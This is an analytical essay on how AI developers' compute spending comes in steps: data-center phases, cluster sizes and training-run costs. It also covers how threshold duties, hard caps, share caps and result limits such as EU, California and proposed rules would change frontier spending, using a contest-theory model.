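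In practice, companies open sites in phases. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of how four of these sites have grown, in thousands of H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power). Figures in italics were projections when Epoch AI published them in mid-2026.

| Site | Capacity after each phase |
|---|---|
| Abilene (OpenAI) | 130 (Sept 2025), 250 (Dec 2025), 510 (May 2026), *1,000 (Nov 2026)* |
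| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 280 (Oct 2025), 560 (Apr 2026), *1,100 (July 2026)* |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic) | 300 (June 2025), 470 (Dec 2025), 690 (Mar 2026), *820 (June 2026)*, *1,700 (Mar 2028)* |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 92 (Oct 2025), 410 (Jan 2026), 490 (Feb 2026), 760 (May 2026), *1,000 (Oct 2026)* |

Capacity at Abilene and Colossus 2 has roughly doubled with each phase, so k is about 2 at those sites. New Carlisle's early phases raised capacity by 20 to 60 percent. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value, so the doublings are fairly secure but the smaller steps are much less certain.

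Developers can also spread their capacity over several sites. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic did so through Fluidstack, which leases data centers and supplies the capacity to AI developers. Fluidstack took five sites of 168 to 430 megawatts from different builders, 1,428 megawatts in all, instead of waiting for one huge campus. Separately, investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. The lenders release the money as the racks arrive, in about 16 stages of roughly $2.2 billion each.

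Those stages are weaker evidence of small steps than they look. They show that suppliers can deliver a gigawatt in small pieces, but Anthropic committed to the lease before the chips arrived, so they don't show that it could back out after the fifth delivery. A contract can commit a developer to a larger step than any single delivery of hardware. Investment in sites also comes in steps. On a single campus, the next size up is typically between 1.2 and 2 times the present one, and a developer willing to use several campuses has more sizes to choose from.

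### Chips and clusters

Chips come in small units. Nvidia sells its GB200 chips in racks of 72, and Bernstein estimates that one rack costs $5.9 million. Of that, $3.4 million is for computing hardware and the rest is the rack's share of the building, power and cooling. At that price, a $35 billion gigawatt site would have about 5,900 racks, and adding one more would raise its cost by less than 0.02%.

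The cluster sizes that companies announce are much further apart. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs" (AI chips). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that 400,000 would come online next, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). At Bernstein's price per rack, those clusters would cost about $8 billion and $33 billion. The second is about four times as large as the first, close to the ratio of 3.75 in the opening example.

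A large ratio between one company's successive clusters doesn't prove that the sizes in between were unavailable, because the company may have waited while the largest clusters grew. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024. At that rate, a developer that ordered a record-sized cluster every two years would find each one about 11 times as powerful as the last, even if suppliers offered every size in between. The increase between leading clusters from 2022 to 2024 was similar. A 2024 cluster of 100,000 H100s had about 13 times the computing power of a 2022 cluster of 24,000 A100s, Nvidia's previous chip. Small errors in the data could change Epoch AI's estimated growth rate considerably. When it perturbed its estimates at random, most of the resulting rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

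A better test compares the sizes of sites that existed at about the same time. Between August 2024 and May 2026, the record for the largest site rose from 80,000 to 760,000 H100-equivalents in eight steps. The largest step doubled the record, the smallest raised it by 4 percent, and the median increase was 26 percent. That median is probably too low for any one developer, because the record passed between companies and none of them could choose freely among all these sites. The steps still show that builders can deliver sites with sizes well between those of one generation and the next.

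Each new chip generation also adds a step. At the 16-bit precision common in training, an A100 performs about 0.3×10^15 operations a second, an H100 about 1×10^15 and a GB200 about 2.5×10^15. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for site power doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. The rest of the 3.3-fold annual growth in computing power, a factor of about 1.4, comes from chips that do more work per watt. A developer that can't get a bigger power connection can therefore still increase its computing power by replacing its chips.

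The market does have gaps at times. In mid-2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, until the second half of 2027. A Google site called Goodnight was due to reach 2 million in October 2027, and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was due to reach 3.5 million a month later. On that schedule, a developer that wants 1.5 million H100-equivalents in one place can't get them before October 2027, and k at the top of the range is about 1.8 until then. The developer could instead train across several connected campuses, which Epoch AI describes as uncommon, though companies have demonstrated it at smaller scales.

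The options for a single large cluster come in steps, usually increases of between 25% and 100%. The tenfold steps suggested by a list of chip generations mostly reflect growth over time.

### The single training run

Once a developer has a cluster, it can choose the size of a run almost continuously, because

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilization × time

Take 100,000 H100 chips, each with a top speed of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second, at 40 percent utilization. In 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, they perform

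100,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1×10^26 FLOP

Changing only the duration gives the following results, with the cost at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Days | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.0×10^26 | $144 million |
| 60 | 2.1×10^26 | $288 million |
| 90 | 3.1×10^26 | $432 million |
| 120 | 4.1×10^26 | $576 million |
| 180 | 6.2×10^26 | $864 million |

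Lengthening or shortening a 90-day run by a day changes its cost by about 1 percent, or $4.8 million, and an hour changes it by a twentieth of a percent. The developer can also use only some of the chips, or switch to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed. Utilization varies too, though it depends more on the type of work than on the developer's choice. Denain and Wu assume lower utilization for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers.

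A bigger cluster mainly shortens training runs. With 400,000 of the same chips at the same utilization, the 90-day run would take 22.5 days. This matters in a race, since a slow run may produce a model that rivals have already beaten. Cluster size does set a practical ceiling on training compute, because nobody will wait three years for a run to finish. Below that ceiling, the amount of training compute doesn't come in steps.

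Shortening a run also doesn't necessarily save money. A developer that has leased 100,000 chips for five years owes the same rent whether a run lasts 80 days or 90, and it will put the freed chips to other work. When it sets the size of a run, it is dividing up capacity it has already committed to pay for. The total spending that enters the contest formula is mostly fixed earlier, when the developer signs for the cluster.

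### How large actual runs have been

Developers usually keep the size of their training runs secret for competitive reasons, so most public figures are outside estimates. On 4 December 2026, however, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train its Claude models. He said most of those released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold in some laws, and some used considerably less. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet IT之家, says that the models below the threshold include some that advanced the frontier, and that McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

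*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that the figure includes post-training, the later stages of training that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. The word "most" still allows for exceptions. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates run sizes from public clues, argues that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above the threshold. Nesov guesses around 3×10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 and perhaps 1.5×10^27 for a larger run that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. The disclosure also led Nesov to halve an earlier estimate for the Opus 4 models, which shows how uncertain such guesses are.

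By Denain and Wu's conversion, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $225 million, or between $120 million and $560 million across their ranges for price and utilization. At 40 percent utilization, all of New Carlisle's March 2026 capacity could complete such a run in a little over four days. Anthropic's runs are evidently smaller than its sites would allow.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was OpenAI's largest training run ever. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations. That figure is plausible, since 100,000 GB200-class chips running at 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision would perform 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days. Astra would then have used about twice as much training compute as xAI's Grok 4 and at least ten times as much as most of the year's Claude models.

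OpenAI's run sizes haven't risen steadily either. Before GPT-5, each numbered GPT model used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, according to Transformer. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its final training run was instead smaller than that of GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. OpenAI had the hardware for a larger run but chose to put its resources elsewhere, which it could hardly have done if run sizes could increase only in 100-fold steps.

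Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected that about 10 notable models would be above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios for 2027 gave about 10 and 80 models. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 FLOP. The forecast projected the size of the largest training run by multiplying investment in the cluster, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. It then distributed the other models below that size according to the historical pattern.

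McCandlish's statement doesn't refute the forecast, because Epoch AI counts a base model and every model post-trained from it as one, while McCandlish was describing released models, several of which may share a base. But Anthropic is one of the few companies that could afford many runs of this size, and it seems to have done few. That makes a total closer to the conservative 10 more likely than it looked in 2025. Any count will be uncertain as long as it depends on outside estimates, which were too high for Claude.

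The disclosure casts more doubt on the forecast's link between the cost of a cluster and the size of a run. Anthropic's access to compute has grown several times over, but most of its runs have stayed below a size that xAI passed in early 2025. Estimates of Anthropic's run sizes based on the size of its sites would have been far too high.

### From runs to whole budgets

Much of the remaining compute goes to experiments and to serving customers. Final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Denain and Wu estimated a much higher share at MiniMax, 22.6 percent, but that figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the estimate is 12.2 percent, close to the shares at OpenAI and Z.ai.

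Three companies are too few to show whether companies behind the frontier devote a larger share to final runs. They might, since they can copy what the leaders have learned and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits that idea if the video models count, but Z.ai doesn't.

OpenAI's later figures suggest that the share hasn't risen. Its R&D compute spending was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, Epoch AI reports, while the final run of its flagship model shrank. For Astra, combining Bernstein's price with an Epoch AI model gives a rough cost. In that model, a gigawatt site full of GB200 racks costs its owner $8.5 billion a year. That is about $20,000 per chip per year, so 116 days on 100,000 chips cost around $0.6 billion, a little over 1 percent of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The yearly cost per chip depends on how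 long the hardware lasts. In the model, the site costs $13 billion a year if servers last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

Developers can easily adjust their R&D budgets by adding or canceling experiments one at a time. Small companies can also adjust their spending easily by renting compute. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute over a year, entirely on cloud services, and Z.ai spent $216 million, mostly on services from outside suppliers. Neither had to finance its own site, and their figures show no sign of a minimum purchase close to the size of their budgets.

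One more leased site is the natural unit to test for a frontier developer. At the cost model's rate of $8.5 million per megawatt per year, the five Fluidstack sites would each cost between $1.4 billion and $3.7 billion a year. Anthropic was spending just under $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Adding or dropping one site would change that spending by 4 to 9 percent. These percentages are rough because Anthropic's chips differ from those in the cost model, but they imply that k is below 1.1 and that the largest possible distance from e* is below 5 percent.

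Some deals are much bigger. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a 2026 deal in which Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. If Anthropic's $40 billion compute bill includes the full $15 billion, and it had no smaller deal to fall back on, it would have spent $25 billion without this one. In that case k was 1.6, and a rule that blocked the deal would have cut Anthropic's compute bill by about 37 percent.

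Whether a smaller deal is available depends on how much capacity is for sale. Epoch AI links a rise of about 30 percent in the price of a chip-hour in early 2026 to tight supply, and Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause. When spare capacity is that scarce, the next size up may be unavailable to a developer because its rival has already rented it. The developer's available set of investment sizes then depends on what the rival buys, but the theorem assumes that it doesn't.

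## Which choices each kind of compute rule removes

Compute rules usually refer to the operations in a training run, the chips in a cluster or a share of a company's computing time, rather than to spending. To translate a rule into dollars, a forecaster has to know which companies it covers, what quantity it limits, whether the limit applies to one model or to the whole company, and what happens to a developer that exceeds the limit.

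A ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP would limit each run to about $225 million. If a single run had accounted for all of the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024, the ban would have cut spending on that run by $275 million. But OpenAI could have moved that money to experiments and still spent its full R&D compute budget, so the ban would have ruled out larger runs without removing any spending level from S. A limit on one use of compute lowers total spending only if the developer can't move the money to other uses or would gain too little from them to justify spending it.

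The table sorts compute rules into four kinds by what they do to a developer's choices.

| Kind of rule | Effect on a developer's choices | Does the theorem apply? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold duty | Adds a cost above a line and removes nothing | Only in part, because the payoff drops at the line | Law in the EU, California, New York and Illinois |
| Hard cap | Removes every level above the limit | Yes, with the extension for caps below e*, if the cap covers all training spending and is the same for both developers | Proposals only |
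| Share cap | Divides a compute budget | Yes, if both developers have the same fixed total | Proposals, including a California bill |
| Limit on a result | Limits how capable or risky a model may be, or how developers may use it | Only if both developers reach the limit at the same cost | Proposals only |

The White House Accord of September 2026 limits neither compute nor the speed of development, so it leaves S unchanged and fits none of these rows.

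### Threshold duties

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A model above the threshold will probably face these duties, though its developer may argue that it doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold that does pose one, but a model that small is unlikely to face the duties.

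California's *SB 53*, approved on 29 September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that exceeds this threshold must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must publish and follow a safety framework, and it faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

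According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers made concessions to opponents by raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold, and dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030. No frontier developer would shrink its revenue to avoid a safety framework, so the compute threshold is the only one of the two tests that could affect these companies' decisions. Most of the compliance work comes with the first model above 10^26 operations, because a company that has already written a framework needs little more than another report for the next model.

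New York and Illinois have followed California with frameworks that *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes as inspired by SB 53. New York's lawmakers amended their law, the RAISE Act, to bring its definitions close to California's, including the 10^26-operation threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws together as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws thus regulate what developers disclose and leave them free to train models of any size. AEI defends this approach on the ground that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

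A threshold duty bans nothing, so both neighbours of e* remain available. If H and L lie on opposite sides of the threshold, the duty reduces the advantage of H over L by the cost of compliance. If both developers face the same duties, the reduction is equal for both, so the identity behind the theorem still holds. With only two levels to choose from, developers pick H if the reduced advantage is still positive.

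The theorem can fail when developers can choose levels other than L and H. Its proof assumes that the payoff curve has no sudden drops, but a duty that applies above a line creates a drop there. A developer might then prefer a level just under the line to both L and H, depending on how the duty's cost compares with the prize.

### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

The draft federal bill that Anthropic backed in November 2026 would set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, the same as Europe's. David Sacks objected that this is about 100 times below the leading models. That is true of GPT-6 Astra, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is less than 10 times the threshold.

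That fact is also the best argument for the lower threshold. Some of those Claude models advanced the frontier, so a rule that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations misses some of the systems it is meant to include.

Sacks has a stronger argument that the threshold could burden smaller companies. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $22 million. Z.ai spent about $27 million on final runs over a year, enough for one model slightly above the threshold. A federal rule based on compute alone could therefore cover companies with a fraction of OpenAI's budget. Adding a revenue test like California's would remove most of that burden while keeping the lower threshold for the largest developers. The California Legislature stated the same aim in its findings, where it called for tracking the frontier without "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

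The significance of both thresholds will soon change. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will grow from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 17 months. SB 53 allows for this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The recommendations that the Governor of California published in November 2026 call for baseline standards that all AI companies must meet. These would also make the threshold less important, because a duty that applies to every developer, regardless of run size, gives nobody a reason to train a smaller model.

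The choice between the two thresholds makes little difference to frontier spending, because both are far below what the largest developers can afford and neither prevents them from spending more.

### Hard caps on runs and hardware

No government has adopted a hard cap on training compute, but two detailed proposals would set caps that differ by a factor of 1,000. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

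| Limit on a run | Cost at $225 million per 10^26 FLOP | Time on 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (MIRI) | $2.2 million | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | $22 million | 3 days |
| 10^26 | $225 million | 29 days |
| 10^27 (Aguirre) | $2.2 billion | 293 days |

Newer chips make the same run cheaper and faster. Astra's run, at an estimated $0.6 billion, came close to Aguirre's limit. His cap would therefore have allowed almost every run completed so far, but it would restrict the next generation. The 400,000-chip cluster due next would reach 10^27 FLOP in about a month. MIRI's limit is a thousand times lower, below the compute used for nearly everything frontier developers now train.

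If a single run made up all of a developer's spending, the effect of either cap would follow from the extended theorem. Run sizes vary almost continuously below the limit, so both developers would train exactly at the limit if they wanted larger runs. But the final run is a small part of the budget. A run at MIRI's cap would cost a negligible $2.2 million, so total spending would depend on what else the agreement let developers do with their chips. MIRI's draft closes off some of these alternatives by restricting research on better algorithms and requiring owners to place clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so an unmonitored cluster could not practically break the ban.

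A limit on hardware comes closer to a limit on spending. Aguirre (2025), in *Chapter 8*, argues that governments can control chips more easily than software, because AI chips are scarce, expensive and hard to make, and because manufacturers can build controls into them. In one design the chapter describes, each chip connects only to other chips on an approved list, which caps the size of a linked cluster. This would remove the larger clusters from a developer's options, but the developer could still buy several separate clusters. Whether that helps depends on how well it can divide its work among them.

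Another of these designs would create steps where none exist now. A chip could run only under a licence for a set amount of computation, and the developer would need a new licence once that amount was used up. If regulators sold these licences in blocks of 10^26 FLOP, a developer could train with 3×10^26 or 4×10^26 FLOP but nothing in between. If other spending stayed in proportion, the theorem would apply to the blocks as it does to clusters, and with r = 1, spending would end up at most half a block from e*. Aguirre has small increments in mind, which would leave spending close to e* unless regulators also limited how many licences a developer could have.

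Aguirre notes that a company can usually avoid a local ban by moving, and concludes that a ban on the most dangerous development has to be international. A national cap also leaves foreign rivals in the contest with options that domestic developers lack. The theorem assumes that both choose from the same set of options, so it fits an international cap better than a national one.

### Share caps

A share cap limits the fraction of a developer's compute that may go to a particular use, without limiting the total. The most specific proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that from January 2027 no company should put more than 15 percent of its compute into making AI more capable. They count experiments on algorithms and data, the training of stronger models, and any safety work that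 also improves capabilities toward that limit.

To make the share measurable, companies would log every job on their chips in chip-hours, adjusted for chip quality. They would sort the jobs by purpose and publish the result, which an independent auditor would check. In an illustrative disclosure, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities R&D and 19 percent for serving customers. The rest is used for safeguards and other research or sits idle.

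If that company's total stayed the same, a 15 percent cap would cut its capabilities compute by 77 percent. If its rival had the same total, the cap would work as a hard cap on capabilities spending, and both would spend up to the cap as long as e* was above it. Companies with different totals would keep their relative positions, so a developer with twice its rival's compute could still spend twice as much on capabilities, and under the Tullock form its chance of winning would not change. A hard cap in dollars would instead bring both companies to the same level of spending.

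The total need not stay the same, however. A developer can earn the right to more capabilities compute by buying more compute for everything else. At a cap of share σ, each dollar of capabilities spending requires (1 − σ)/σ dollars of other compute, which is $5.67 at 15 percent. Suppose customers' payments return a fraction ρ of each extra dollar spent on other uses. When the cap binds, the net cost of a capabilities dollar is

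P = 1 + (1 − ρ)(1 − σ)/σ

and the condition from the original contest gives e* = rv/(4P). This derivation assumes two identical developers, freely adjustable spending and the same ρ at every scale.

The next table applies it to a developer that would spend $10 billion on compute without a cap, including $6.4 billion on capabilities. The other $3.6 billion already earns back its cost. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

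| Share of extra spending earned back (ρ) | Net cost of a capabilities dollar | Capabilities spending | Total compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1.00 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | 4.1 | 27.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.83 | 1.7 | 11.1 |
| 0 | 6.67 | 1.0 | 6.4 |

A share cap reduces capabilities spending in every case, but total compute spending can rise. When developers recover 90 percent of what they spend on other compute, the cap cuts capabilities spending by only 36 percent and nearly triples the total. Chip supply would prevent an increase anywhere near that large within a year, and customers would probably not keep paying at the same rate for so much more service. The result still shows that a share cap only weakly limits spending by a company with a growing, profitable business. Idle chips could weaken the cap further if they count toward the total, as in the illustrative disclosure,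 because a developer could then use another 15 chips for capabilities for every 100 it left idle.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that their cap would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress once AI systems do most AI research, by one year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement. They say they aren't very confident in any particular detail. If developers responded by expanding their total compute, as in the table, the delay would be shorter than with a fixed total.

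*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier proposal from the same group, suggests setting minimum shares of compute for certain uses. For example, a company might have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 percent for private capabilities work, compared with 64 percent in the illustrative disclosure, which is a 92 percent cut if total compute stayed the same. Requiring 100 percent for customers would amount to a complete pause.

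The plan's publication requirement also means that auditors would not have to decide whether a project improves safety or capabilities. The company would have to release nearly all the code and outputs, so rivals could copy its discoveries. Those discoveries would give the company little competitive advantage, even if they made everyone's models better.

### The California bill

State Senator Josh Becker introduced a share cap in the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December 2026, the first day of the new legislative session. His office had announced the bill in a video dated 4 December (*Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*). Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor of the bill, which is not yet law.

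According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), a California bill would limit the share of compute that the largest developers devote to recursive self-improvement (using AI to build more capable AI). Developers would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train other models, and publish monthly reports that independent evaluators check. The California Office of Emergency Services would adjust the compute limit and the waiting period every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them.

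A day later, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) described a weaker mechanism. The emergency office may intervene only after a finding that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. It could then limit frontier research, restrict the automation of AI research, require that a minimum share of compute go to reducing risks, or delay the internal use of new models.

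These accounts imply different forecasts. An automatic cap would divide every covered developer's budget as soon as it took effect. A power to intervene would not change the choices available to developers until the office used it, but they would weigh the chance of intervention when they ordered chips. Neither account gives a percentage, so no one can yet calculate the size of the cut. The effect also depends on which research counts toward the limit. A limit on self-improvement alone would leave room for research led by people, which Larsen and Dean's definition would count.

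The theorem would apply poorly to either version of the bill because it requires each developer's set of options to stay fixed. A developer in fifth place could escape the limits by letting the sixth overtake it, and quarterly adjustments might respond to how fast the labs move. In both cases, one developer's options would depend on what the others do.

Lawmakers have also proposed reducing the permitted share to zero. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which Senator Jerry McNerney is sponsoring separately from Becker's bill. In Congress, Representative Ro Khanna has a similarly named plan, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that it would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties.

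### Limits on results

The remaining proposals regulate what a model achieves or how a company uses it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits on pretraining loss. Pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. A lower loss generally means a more capable model, so the rule would forbid a loss below some limit.

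Researchers often approximate the relation between loss ℓ and training compute C by a curve of the form

ℓ = ℓ₀ + A·C^(−α)

Here ℓ₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can eliminate, and A and α are positive constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. Solving for C gives the compute at which a model reaches the limit ℓ₁:

C₁ = (A/(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀))^(1/α)

For a developer with fixed methods, a limit on loss is therefore equivalent to a hard cap of C₁ on the pretraining run. The two rules differ when methods improve. Suppose that each year better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of three, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute. A run that reaches the loss limit for $1 billion today would cost about $240 million a year from now. Under a fixed FLOP cap, the cost of the largest legal run would fall only to about $710 million, and that run would produce a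 better model than this year's.

The theorem applies if both developers have the same methods and therefore the same C₁. If one is more efficient, it reaches the limit with less compute, and the two no longer choose from the same set. The rule also covers only one stage of training, so a developer could keep spending on reinforcement learning after pretraining without breaking it.

Lifland and colleagues propose a different restriction, which would limit the models that companies may use to automate their own research, for instance to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This could slow progress considerably without changing spending. If the rule made every dollar of research 40 percent less productive for both developers, their competitive weights would fall by the same factor. That factor cancels out of each developer's chance of winning, so e* would remain rv/4 as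 long as the prize stayed the same.

Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself, with independent assessors judging whether a company stays below, say, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A developer with safer methods could then build more capable models than its rivals, which would reward investment in those methods. Each developer's options would also depend on its research choices and on an assessor's judgment. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that such judgments are subjective, which leaves the rule exposed to an incompetent or malicious government.

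## When crossing a threshold brings duties instead of a ban

When crossing a compute threshold triggers duties, a developer that planned to go slightly over may stop at the threshold to avoid the cost of complying, while one that planned to go far over will cross it and pay that cost. The contest model shows the point at which developers switch from stopping to crossing.

Let T be the threshold, in dollars of training spending, and K the cost of the duties. Assume two identical developers that can choose any level of spending, with r = 1 and e* above T. Assume also that K is the same however far a developer's spending exceeds T, and that paying K doesn't change anyone's chance of winning. The formulas below follow from these assumptions and are not published results.

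### The cost that keeps both developers at the threshold

Suppose the rival spends T. A developer that crosses the threshold will choose its best response, √(vT) − T. Since v = 4e*, that equals 2√(e*T) − T, an amount between T and e*. Its expected net payoff there is (2√e* − √T)² − K. If it stays at T, it wins half the time and expects 2e* − T. Crossing therefore gains it nothing, and both developers staying at T is an equilibrium, if

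K ≥ 2(√e* − √T)²

Now suppose the rival spends e*. A developer that also spends e* expects e* − K. To avoid the duties, its best option is to spend exactly T, because its payoff rises with spending all the way up to e*. That gives it 4e*T/(e* + T) − T. Both developers spending e* therefore remains an equilibrium if

K ≤ (e* − T)² / (e* + T)

The table gives both limits as percentages of e*.

| Threshold | Both spend e* if K is at most | Both stay at T if K is at least |
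|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 90% | 0.53% | 0.53% |
| 75% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 17.2% |
| 25% | 45% | 50% |
| 10% | 74% | 94% |

The limits differ because a developer that leaves T while its rival stays there can pick the best level between T and e*, so stopping it takes a slightly larger K. If T and e* were the only levels available, both limits would equal (e* − T)²/(e* + T), as the identity that Klunover and Morgan proved requires.

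When K falls between the two limits, no pair of fixed choices is stable. One developer can't stay at T while the other crosses, because the incentive to spend more grows when a rival below e* raises its spending. If crossing is worthwhile for one, it is even more worthwhile for the other. In the only equilibrium, each developer randomizes between T and one higher level. With e* at $1 billion, a threshold of $0.5 billion and duties costing $170 million, each stays at the threshold with probability 38 percent and otherwise spends about $0.96 billion. Although the developers are identical, one crosses and the other doesn't 47 percent of the time. For thresholds above half of e*, this range of K is less than half a percent of e* wide, so a forecaster can ignore it.

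### Why small costs can have large effects

The condition for staying at T can also be solved for the threshold. If K is a fraction κ of e*, the duties can hold both developers at a threshold no further below e* than the fraction

d = √(2κ) − κ/2

Duties that cost 1 percent of a developer's planned spending can lead it to cut spending to a threshold up to about 14 percent below its plan. For a developer to cut its spending to a threshold at half its plan, the duties must cost about 17 percent of planned spending.

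The square root appears because the payoff curve is nearly flat around its peak. With e* at $1 billion and the rival spending the same, a developer that spends 1 percent less than planned loses about $50,000 in expected payoff. Spending 10 percent less loses it $5.3 million, and 50 percent less loses it $167 million. A duty will keep the developer below the threshold if complying would cost more than this loss, which is much smaller than the cut in spending. Near the peak, the loss as a fraction of e* is about half the square of the fractional cut, so a duty must cost about four times as much to make the developer cut twice as far. This approximation is the same for any decisiveness r up to 1, so a forecaster can use it without knowing r.

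When the threshold is far below the optimum, e*, the same duty doesn't change how much a developer spends on training. A developer that crosses pays K once, and since K doesn't grow with spending, it then spends as much on training as it would have without the rule. If e* is $1 billion and the duties cost $10 million, a threshold of $864 million holds both developers at $864 million, but with a threshold of $860 million both would cross and spend $1 billion.

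Developers also gain when the threshold deters them from crossing it. Each saves $136 million compared with its original plan, still wins half the time, and pays nothing for duties.

### What compliance costs

The most detailed published estimate of compliance costs, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), predates the final text of the EU's AI Act. It covers the strictest version then under negotiation, which required developers to evaluate their models, bring in independent experts, and maintain technical documentation and a quality management system. Assuming San Francisco salaries and five additional full-time staff for at least three months, it put the total at about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. Since a hundredfold increase in compute less than doubles the cost, treating K as fixed is reasonable.

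The estimated compliance costs are 1.34 percent of investment at 10^24 FLOP, 0.42 percent at 10^25 and 0.07 percent at 10^26. By the formula, these costs could keep developers at a threshold that is at most 16, 9 and 4 percent below their plans, respectively. However, The Future Society counts the full price of the chips and a year of labour as investment, about €234 million for a model at 10^25. Renting enough computing for one such run costs about $22 million by Denain and Wu's conversion. The same duties cost about 5 percent of that amount, which raises the maximum gap between threshold and plan from 9 to 29 percent. For a developer that can reuse or resell its chips, counting their full purchase price therefore understates the cost of compliance relative to investment.

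Estimates for American rules start much lower. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required quarterly notices from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations or acquiring very large clusters. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total for between zero and 15 companies. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) divides this among 15 companies to get 333 hours each. Three industry groups objected that the department's total was far too low, and the head of a payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

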